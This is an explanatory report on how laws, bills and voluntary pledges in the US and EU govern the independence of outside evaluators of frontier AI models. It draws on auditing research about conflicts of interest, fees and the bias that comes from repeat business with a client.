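# Independence of third-party evaluators when regulators require AI tests

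## What a required outside test is, and what independence means

In a third-party evaluation, an outside organisation (the evaluator) tests an AI system built by another company (the developer). Developers routinely test their own systems before release, but customers, investors and governments have little means of confirming the results because many of the details are confidential and take an expert to interpret. Some governments have therefore begun to require frontier developers, the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models, to bring in an outside evaluator.

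An evaluator depends on the developer for access to an unreleased model, information about how the developer built it, and often a fee. The developer has a large commercial interest in a good result. Financial auditors have been in much the same position for decades, and the terms their profession uses to describe it also apply to AI.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

Four terms recur in laws and company announcements, and they cover quite different work.

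| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A test of what an AI system can do or tends to do | An evaluator sets a model a series of virology problems to see how much expert help it could give |
| Compliance audit | A check of whether a developer follows a law or its own published safety rules | An auditor reads a developer's records to see whether staff ran the tests the company had promised |
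| Certification | A formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard | A certification body confirms that a company's management of AI meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that an organisation is competent to evaluate, audit or certify others | A national accreditation body examines the certification body itself |

Frontier AI auditing still had no accreditation programme of its own in January 2026, when *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommended setting one up. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body, gave a looser form of official approval in February 2025, when it chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale AI's main business is supplying training data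 for AI, and it was to develop the test criteria jointly with the institute.

"Audit" has the least settled meaning of the four words. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a formalised evaluation of a model. Brundage and colleagues use it more broadly, for work in which an outsider with deep access to non-public information verifies the developer's safety and security claims and measures its systems and practices against standards. Under a narrow law the word may mean only a compliance audit, which a developer can pass without anyone running a new test on its model. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, says an AI audit should cover both whether a system is fit for purpose, which takes testing, and whether the developer kept adequate documentation, which an auditor can determine by reading.

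### Who does the testing

Developers still do most of the testing themselves. Before releasing its Astra model, for example, OpenAI assessed the model's hacking ability against a "Critical" threshold, as it described in *Path to Astra*. The threshold comes from OpenAI's safety framework, its published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks, so the company both set the threshold and ran the test. Customers may also test a model. A hospital that tries one on its own paperwork before buying has every reason to be strict, but it cares about its own use and will seldom look for risks to anyone else.

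A third party neither builds nor buys the AI system being tested. NTIA wrote in 2024 that developers had better access to the relevant material and more mature methods than outsiders, but that companies evaluating themselves may be more forgiving. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, gives three reasons for bringing in outsiders: to confirm a developer's claims, to add a second, independent method, and to supplement the developer's expertise. Independence matters far more for confirmation than for expertise. A company that wants a virologist's advice needs skill above all, but a regulator checking the company's claim needs an evaluator who can reject it without hurting their own interests.

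Evaluators come in several legal forms. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, is a tax-exempt nonprofit, according to its *Privacy Notice*. SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, is also a nonprofit, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Transluce, a San Francisco lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems, is a nonprofit too. It hosted the launch of a network of evaluators, which it advertised in *AI Evaluator Forum*. The network's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions of access, autonomy and disclosure for outside evaluations.

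Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and hidden goals, used to operate under a nonprofit sponsor. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It has taken money from investors and has a separate product team. Vals AI is a private company that scores models on professional work such as law and finance. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture, which owns the British AI company Faculty, would supply embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with almost the same access as employees.

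Governments do some of the testing themselves. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation succeeded the AI Safety Institute, which was part of the Department of Commerce. Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are working towards common methods, as described in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). A government institute does not depend on developers' fees, but it answers to politicians, and Brundage and colleagues call for freedom from political as well as commercial influence.

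### One check from start to finish

Suppose a frontier developer is about to release a model and a law requires an outside evaluation first. Most outside checks so far have been voluntary, so the examples below come from voluntary work.

The law applies once a developer crosses some threshold, usually of computing power or revenue, and the developer holds the figures that show whether it has. In a compliance audit, the developer may also have written the standard, because the auditor may be checking it against its own safety framework. A company can make such an audit easier to pass by keeping its commitments vague.

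Next the developer engages an evaluator. Unless the law provides otherwise, the developer chooses the evaluator, negotiates the scope of the work and often pays for it. Brundage and colleagues describe these agreements as custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they find that developers can substantially influence timing, scope and publication. The evaluator also has a stake, since it usually wants to work on the next model too.

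The two sides then agree on access. In its published principles, SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will get, and also for one without safety filters, because a determined user may find a way around them. An evaluator who sees only the filtered version can report on the filters but may miss what the model can do without them. Evaluators also need time, and NPR reports that an independent evaluation under AEF-1 often needs at least 20 business days. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that some problems arise earlier in development, so even generous access to the finished model comes too late for them, and evaluators need to be inside the company. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion, but its point about timing doesn't depend on that interest.

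Evaluators usually test a system by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort an evaluator puts into getting a model to show its full ability. A half-hearted test for a dangerous skill favours the developer, because a model that fails the task looks safe. Evaluators also depend on what the developer's staff tell them, which can lead to conflict. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

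After the test, the developer commonly reads a draft of the report so that it can point out trade secrets. This is reasonable, but it also gives the developer a chance to press for softer wording. The developer may publish its own summary of the findings in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, and readers may never see anything else. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems, some by developers and some by outsiders, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). A reader of a typical report could learn what was tested but almost nothing about the terms of the test. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests.

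Finally, somebody relies on the result. A regulator may accept it as proof of compliance, a board may approve the release, and a business may buy the product without running its own tests. Brundage and colleagues add that insurers may use it to set premiums, and courts to judge whether a company took reasonable care. They propose giving the full report to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while everyone else would read a summary or a redacted version. The developer can also advertise the favourable parts, or keep citing the report after changing the system, and an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

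### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish being independent from appearing independent. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants defines both in its international code of ethics (IESBA, 2025). Independence in fact, which the code calls independence of mind, is a state of mind that lets a person reach a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that "a reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that the person's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

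Outsiders cannot observe an evaluator's state of mind, so enforceable rules mostly concern the appearance of independence, as judged by shareholdings, past employment and other clients. A prohibited tie does not show that a given report is wrong, and an evaluator with no ties can still be careless or timid. To find out whether the evaluator's judgement was compromised, someone has to compare the report with the facts, for example by repeating part of the work (a back-check).

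The imagined third party in IESBA's appearance test need not be an accountant but must also know the relevant facts. In AI, outside observers often lack those facts. Only three of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined described the evaluators' background.

### The five threats

The IESBA code sorts threats to independence into five categories. It binds accountants, not AI evaluators as such, but each category has a counterpart in AI evaluation.

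A self-interest threat is the danger that a financial or other interest will sway the evaluator's judgement. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of an evaluator that comes to depend on regular contracts from a single AI company. They also mention evaluators who hold shares in a developer, which is likely when staff have come from AI companies and cannot yet sell their shares. Non-cash benefits can also create this threat. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies.

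Self-review arises when evaluators must judge work that they or colleagues at their firm did earlier. Apollo is developing tools to monitor AI coding agents and is looking for users among the companies that build or use the most advanced agents. If a developer adopted such a tool and then hired Apollo to assess the developer's safeguards, Apollo would be evaluating its own product.

An advocacy threat is the risk that an evaluator will promote a client's position so far that it loses its objectivity. Accenture, for example, has a separate business relationship with Anthropic in which it promotes the use of Anthropic's tools in other companies. A damning report from Accenture's evaluators would make those tools harder to sell. The relationship also creates a self-interest threat. IESBA recognizes that one circumstance can create more than one type of threat.

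Familiarity is the danger that a long or close relationship makes an evaluator too sympathetic. METR disclosed in one report that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with such staff. Embedded evaluators will face this danger by design, since they spend their days alongside the people whose work they assess.

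The last category is intimidation, meaning real or perceived pressure that deters someone from acting objectively. IESBA's examples include the threat of replacement after a disagreement over how to report something. The obvious fear for an AI evaluator is that it will lose access to the next model if its report is harsh, and that fear can deter it from reporting objectively even if the developer never makes a threat. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He is not neutral, since Apollo named him to its board in January 2026.

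A threat does not automatically disqualify an accountant. The code requires the accountant to judge whether the threat is at an acceptable level and, if not, to remove the cause, apply safeguards or give up the work.

### Money, methods and publication

A developer may control an evaluator's payment, its methods, and its freedom to publish. Whoever controls the methods chooses which tests to run and how to interpret the results, and whoever controls publication decides whether anyone else sees them. An evaluator can be independent in one of these ways without the others. For example, it might refuse all fees but sign a contract that forbids publication, or it might accept a fee and keep full control of the tests and the report.

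SecureBio and METR set different limits on what they accept from developers. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes nothing from others. It discloses in its public reports which companies paid, and its funding never depends on the results. It chooses its own methods and, where it judges disclosure appropriate, publishes its own report alongside the company's. A developer may ask it to redact confidential business information, but not to hide a poor result. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and NPR reports that it has autonomy over its research methods. But it still depends on developers' goodwill because it uses a significant quantity of free tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models.

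Both descriptions come from the evaluators themselves, and outsiders can seldom read the underlying contracts. Even taken at face value, the descriptions show why banning fees from developers would only partly protect independence. A contract could still let the developer choose the test dates or withhold the report.

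## What laws, bills and pledges require

As of early December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union yet requires frontier developers to have their models or safety practices checked by an outside party. Illinois will be the first US state to require this, with annual independent audits from 2028. Its law goes further than the safety laws for large AI developers that California and New York had already passed, which don't require such audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). New York City already requires outside audits of automated hiring tools, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires them for the largest online platforms.

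Most other measures on frontier AI either regulate evaluators without requiring anyone to hire one, or are still bills or pledges. In September 2026 California enacted SB 813, which will have the state designate qualified evaluators, and AB 1405, which will require AI auditors to register. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require an annual audit of large developers and continuing assessment of the largest. The EU has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and its AI Act gives a role to "notified bodies", mostly private organisations that check certain high-risk products before sale. Six American companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors.

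| Measure | Who is checked | What is checked | Who chooses and pays | Independence rule | Who gets the full report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Compliance with the law and the developer's own safety framework | Developer | No financial interest either way; fee cannot depend on the result | Developer; the state and public get a redacted copy | 1 January 2028 |
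| California SB 813 | Nobody has to be | Risks of an AI system or model | Client | Freedom from the client's control; fee cannot depend on the result | No rule | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody has to be | Controls needed to comply with state law | Client | No impairing interest; no auditing of one's own work | Client | 1 January 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act: annual audit | Developers spending at least $1 billion on AI over three years | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Developer | Same as Illinois | Developer, and probably the Commerce Department | One year after enactment |
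| FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | Developers spending at least $10 billion on AI over three years | Whether protection against catastrophic risk is adequate | Developer chooses a licensed evaluator; no fee rule | Independence from the AI industry | Commerce Department and developer | One year after the first suitable licence |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models | The model itself | Developer | Evaluator must be independent and qualified | Developer; the EU's AI Office where confidentiality allows | In use since August 2025 |
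| EU notified bodies | Makers of some high-risk systems | Quality management and technical documentation | Maker | Independence from the maker and its competitors; no consultancy | Maker; authorities learn of certificates and refusals | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| White House Accord | Six companies | No legally fixed scope | Company | No legally binding rule | No legally binding rule | Pledged by 31 December 2026 |

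### What is compulsory, and when

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must hire a third party for an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets the definition, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins (2026) write in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* that this duty has "no analog in California or New York law".

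The penalty for skipping the audit is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. Even for a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A large developer that obeys will probably do so for its reputation, or because its customers and insurers expect it.

California's SB 813 doesn't require an audit. Legislators rewrote it several times, so older summaries can mislead, and essays written before September 2026 may describe it as a failed bill. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how much legislators removed. Under the original version, the state attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.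 A later version would have created a state commission. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have published minimum compliance standards for AI systems and "advanced safety standards" for those that went well beyond the minimum.

The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September contains neither the presumption nor the commission. It gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), and states that no developer has to engage one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Sen. McNerney's office also describes the framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

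The presumption would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, because a certificate that protects its buyer in court is valuable even if the checks behind it were weak. Dropping the presumption reduced that incentive but did not remove it, because a court may still treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

AB 1405 regulates the sellers of AI audits but does not require companies to buy them. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The public registry must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement by California.

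Connecticut is running a smaller experiment. Senate Bill 5 set up a pilot in which third parties would verify compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations to take part. The governor signed the bill, and its provisions take effect between October 2026 and January 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. Legislators then replaced the pilot with a very similar one in House Bill 5222, now the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). The new version also calls for an outside evaluation of the pilot, with recommendations, according to a separate analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). With so few participants, the pilot can't provide much evidence about a national market, but it could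 show whether private verifiers and a state consumer agency can work together.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would impose much heavier duties. Its July 2026 text uses the same computing threshold as Illinois but adds a spending test. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous 36 months and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. The lower tier would cover a start-up that has spent heavily on training but sold very little, which Illinois would not.

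Large developers would need a compliance audit every year. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment. The IVO would decide how often to report, but at least every six months. If an IVO concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to file a supplemental report. The Commerce Department could also order an assessment at any time.

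The annual audits would begin one year after enactment. The duty to retain an IVO would begin one year after the department first licensed an evaluator with capacity for the work, or later for a company that entered the top tier after that. If no qualified organisation applied for a licence, the assessments would never start. This protects developers from a duty they could not meet, but makes the strictest part of the bill depend on a market that barely exists.

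The July text would also have prevented states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among that clause's targets, so Congress could have displaced Illinois's audits before the first one took place. Trahan has since revised the bill. In December 2026, the news outlet Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that her new version sets no binding federal safety standards and would leave stronger state laws in place. The July text remains useful as a detailed design for licensing evaluators, but Congress may never vote on those clauses.

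Transformer also described two rival proposals, neither of them law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

Illinois's SB 315 lets the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer may then comply with the federal rules instead, and breaking them would count as a violation of the Illinois law.

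Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, currently comes closest to imposing that duty on frontier developers. Its signatories commit to using independent external evaluators, with exceptions. Signing is voluntary, and a company that declines can show compliance with the Act in another way. A signatory that ignored the commitment would weaken its own evidence of compliance. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models in August 2026.

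Notified bodies belong to a different part of the AI Act, the rules for high-risk systems. Most uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as software for hiring or for marking exams, need only a check by the maker. Biometric systems need a notified body if the maker has not fully applied recognised EU standards, or if no such standards exist. AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's approval procedure, which often already involves a notified body. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

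The nearest deadline is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September 2026. A company that missed the deadline would be embarrassed and would displease the administration, but it would not break any law. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due only on 31 January 2027, so the companies will be choosing their auditors before the standards are settled.

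### Audits of compliance and tests of models

Under Illinois's SB 315, the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the section on safety frameworks, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow one. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets its risk thresholds, secures its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and manages risks from using its own models internally. The auditor's report must describe whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls.

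Those duties do not require the auditor to test a model. One of the ten subjects is the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, the developer must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. But SB 315 does not specify how many outside tests a developer needs or how demanding they should be.

The Illinois law lets the auditor see all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. This access may be enough to compare records with promises, but it would hardly be enough to find out what a model can do. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit provision uses most of the Illinois wording but extends access to records, personnel and systems, so an auditor could question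 staff and examine the systems directly.

The IVO assessment in the FRONTIER Act involves a much harder judgement, because the evaluator must decide whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as protection good enough that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. A virology test can inform this judgement but can't settle it, since the evaluator would also need to estimate the model's benefits to society and the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Two honest evaluators could disagree widely, and a developer choosing between them would prefer the more optimistic one.

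An IVO would probably test models, since licence applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The bill leaves the minimum requirements for assessments to regulation and does not require any particular test.

Under the EU code, signatories commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate the model itself for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, another model that has already been through a full risk assessment. They can also skip it if they searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find one. In that case, they must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

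Both exceptions seem reasonable, because repeating every test after a minor update would waste scarce expertise, and a company can't hire evaluators if there are none. But the developer is the first to decide whether each exception applies, and it benefits if one does. A regulator would have to check closely whether the new model really resembles the old one, and whether the developer offered terms that a serious evaluator could accept.

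Notified bodies mostly examine how a company manages quality and whether its technical documentation shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. They can ask for more evidence, and they can test the system themselves if the company's tests do not satisfy them.

### Who chooses the evaluator and pays the fee

Whenever these schemes involve hiring a private evaluator, the company being examined hires it. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. It does not license auditors or keep an approved list. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the lack of an accreditation programme suggests that frontier AI does not yet have a settled set of them.

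The Illinois law lets a developer pay its auditor, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. SB 813 lets an IVO accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, and AB 1405 treats reasonable compensation for an audit as compatible with independence. The FRONTIER Act repeats the Illinois fee rule for its annual audits but has no equivalent for IVO assessments, so any limit on those fees would have to come from the licensing regulations.

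These rules prevent a developer from promising an auditor a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the year after a critical report. A critical report could also be expensive, because Illinois can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks. An auditor that records a serious breach may be giving the attorney general evidence against the client paying its fee.

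Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to pay the state a proportionate share of the cost of administering the law. The Illinois General Assembly could have used this levy to pay for audits, but it used the money to fund the regulator and left the audit fee to private negotiation.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to requiring someone else to check an evaluator's findings. The bill would let the Commerce Department require a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment, or a licensed IVO to prepare one, to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. It does not specify that a different IVO must do the work, or who would pay for it. The department would learn much less if the original evaluator repeated its own assessment.

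### What counts as independent

SB 315 forbids a developer from hiring an auditor if either has "a financial interest" in the other. The law does not define the phrase. It clearly covers shares, but many of the ties between today's evaluators and developers are not shareholdings. For instance, Accenture promotes Anthropic's products to other companies, and METR uses free tokens from developers. An Illinois court might treat either arrangement as a financial interest, or decide that the legislature meant only ownership and investment.

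SB 315's ban applies to the auditing organisation but not expressly to each person who works on the audit. The audit report must list these people and disclose any conflicts of interest they have. If one of them owned stock in the developer, the report would have to disclose it, but SB 315 does not plainly disqualify that person. It also does not require a developer to change auditors after a set number of years, and it does not bar an auditor from selling the developer other services.

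AB 1405 prohibits an audit if the auditor has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. This wording is broad enough to cover a reselling agreement. To address the self-review threat, the risk that auditors will assess their own work, the bill bars them from evaluating a system or control that they materially designed or operated for the client. An individual may not work on the audit if, within the previous 12 months, they held a job at the client that involved material responsibility for the subject being audited.

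An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after completing its audit. The final law is weaker. It bars individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can approach the client about one as soon as the audit is over.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they comply with their own profession's standards, including the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Accountants have long experience with conflicts of interest, and the exemption spares them from following two sets of rules. But their standards were developed around financial statements, and the exemption also covers AB 1405's requirement that the audit team have the specialised expertise the work demands. California would therefore rely on the profession's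 general duty of competence to keep an accounting firm from taking on a frontier AI audit that it doesn't understand.

The state has yet to write the detailed criteria for SB 813. The Government Operations Agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest, has no operational or management dependence on the company it assesses, and reaches conclusions free from that company's control. The agency must also convene working groups on the standards, and these groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the systems work and may object to proposals that favor a rival, but their companies share an interest in criteria that are easy to meet.

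Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant for an IVO licence would have to show independence from "the artificial intelligence industry", not just from one client. The licensing rules would require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue, and to audit the ties of their own staff and leaders. Applicants would also have to name their subcontractors, who would face the same conflict rules, and explain how their methods would keep up with changes in the technology. A senior IVO official would certify in every report that the organisation had no conflicts of interest.

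This is the most demanding standard of the group and the hardest to apply. An organisation that specialises in assessing frontier developers may earn nearly all its income from them. Such an organisation could not get a licence if officials read the condition strictly, but if they read it loosely, almost anyone who did not own shares in an AI company would qualify. The bill's sponsors evidently saw the difficulty, since the bill orders the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on the supply and independence of IVOs.

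The Commerce Department could revoke a licence if an IVO lost its independence, or if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected and the IVO had not warned of the problem. Injured people could do much less, because the bill makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless someone can prove by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Without some protection, few small nonprofits would risk assessing a model that might contribute to a billion-dollar disaster. But this immunity would leave a careless evaluator with little to fear beyond losing its licence.

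The EU's rules for notified bodies are stricter on outside business than the Illinois law. A notified body must be independent of the system's maker, the maker's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body and its assessors may not help design, develop, market or use high-risk AI systems, and may not offer consultancy that would compromise their judgement. The maker still chooses which notified body to approach.

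### Who can read the full report

Under SB 315, the auditor gives its full report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. The developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns permit, it must explain what type of material it removed and why.

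The law entitles the two state bodies to see the report on request, but only "with redactions", and gives them no express right to the unredacted version. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one, perhaps during an investigation. Ordinarily, though, the company decides what its regulator may read about the company's failings, and SB 315 gives officials no procedure for challenging a redaction they suspect is excessive.

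The FRONTIER Act would give the government much more access to IVO assessments. The IVO would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold the final text. The IVO would have to state in the report any material limits on its access. The department and the US attorney general could demand the unredacted report and the evidence behind it. The public would see a redacted version within 30 days, and officials who thought the developer had removed too much could ask the department to review the redactions.

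The bill is less clear about whether the government would get an unredacted report of the annual compliance audit. One clause gives it access to a redacted report, as in Illinois. Another requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes under the same part of the bill to send the department an unredacted copy. That probably includes audit reports, but the bill doesn't say so explicitly.

California requires much less disclosure. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the client and keeps the supporting records for at least ten years. The report must describe the audit's limits, including gaps in the auditor's access, but the law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. Under SB 813, IVOs must report annually to the Government Operations Agency and the legislature on their methods and on funding changes that bear on their independence. Those reports would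 help officials judge an evaluator, but they need not include its findings about any particular company.

Signatories to the EU code send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on each of their most capable models. They include the external evaluators' own reports where confidentiality obligations allow. A company that used no external evaluator for a risk must explain which exception applied, so the regulator at least learns that nobody outside the company tested the model for it.

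## When the developer chooses and pays the evaluator

AI evaluation is too new to show whether developers get more lenient evaluations when they choose and pay their evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) and *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) warn that evaluators who depend on repeat business have a reason to be lenient, but both argue from incentives. Most of the evidence on whether such incentives change results comes from financial auditing and credit rating.

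### How a result can bend without fraud

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) tried to explain why auditors had approved the misleading accounts of companies such as Enron, the energy firm that collapsed in 2001. They concluded that deliberate corruption is probably the exception, and that most professionals don't notice the pressures that gradually push them towards the client's preferred answer. They call this process "moral seduction".

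The pressure on an AI evaluator to please the developer would begin before anyone signed a contract. Companies can pick a financial auditor who seems likely to approve their accounts, and Moore and colleagues write that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. An AI evaluator that wants more work would have to expect developers to do the same.

The evaluator may also have lost money to win the client. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises the accounting economist Linda DeAngelo's 1981 explanation of why auditors do this. An auditor spends more in its first year with a company than in later years because it has to learn the business. The winning bidder will then have an advantage over rivals, so bidders compete by offering a first fee below cost ("low-balling"). The winner recovers the loss through later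 fees that exceed its costs.

Suppose a hypothetical evaluator spends $3 million on its first evaluation for a developer and $2 million on each later one. It bids $2 million for the first job and loses $1 million. If it then charges $2.5 million a year, it needs two more years of work to break even. Both sides know that the evaluator will lose $1 million if the developer leaves after the first report.

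Researchers disagree about how much harm low first fees, or low-balling, do. Moore and colleagues cite some evidence that low-balling makes auditors more willing to give in to clients, and other work that suggests the opposite. Cho, Kwon and Krishnan (2020) call the earlier research on low-balling and audit quality inconclusive in *Audit fee lowballing*. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall as they gain experience with a client. An AI evaluator's costs might fall less than an accounting auditor's, because a developer can replace its models and tools within months.

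Next, the developer and evaluator agree on the scope of the test. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* relays a warning from OpenAI that a model's performance depends on its "harness", meaning the tools, memory and budget around it. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, compares testing a bare model to crash-testing an engine instead of a car. A test with a small budget and a basic harness therefore reveals less of what the model can do, even if the report on the test is accurate.

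Then the evaluator has to interpret the results. Suppose a model fails a hacking task 19 times and almost succeeds once. One evaluator might treat the near miss as noise and another as a warning. According to Moore and colleagues, people with a stake in a conclusion, including trained professionals, concentrate on the evidence for it and look harder for faults in the evidence against it. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports later experiments in which affiliation with an interested party swayed people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said.

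A developer can influence a report's final wording by commenting on a draft. People are more willing to approve a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves, so an evaluator who would never have written "no meaningful risk" may accept it as the developer's edit.

With annual audits, small concessions can also lead to larger ones. Moore and colleagues hypothesize that this is partly how Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, came to approve its accounts. In their account, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass in the first year. In the second, it overlooks something slightly worse, because objecting would mean explaining the first decision. By the fourth, the auditor and the client are together hiding what they did in earlier years. An AI auditor that accepts a loose reading of a developer's safety framework could go on to make larger concessions in the same way.

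Unconscious bias is hard to prove in any single case. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) held hearings on auditor independence in 2000, its commissioners looked for an email or memo that showed deliberate corruption. The accounting industry replied that nobody had shown that consulting work had tainted even one audit. Moore and colleagues answer that an auditor who sincerely believes a biased conclusion will never write such a memo. Because their theory can't be tested on a single audit, researchers have to compare groups of auditors who work under different rules, as economists later did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

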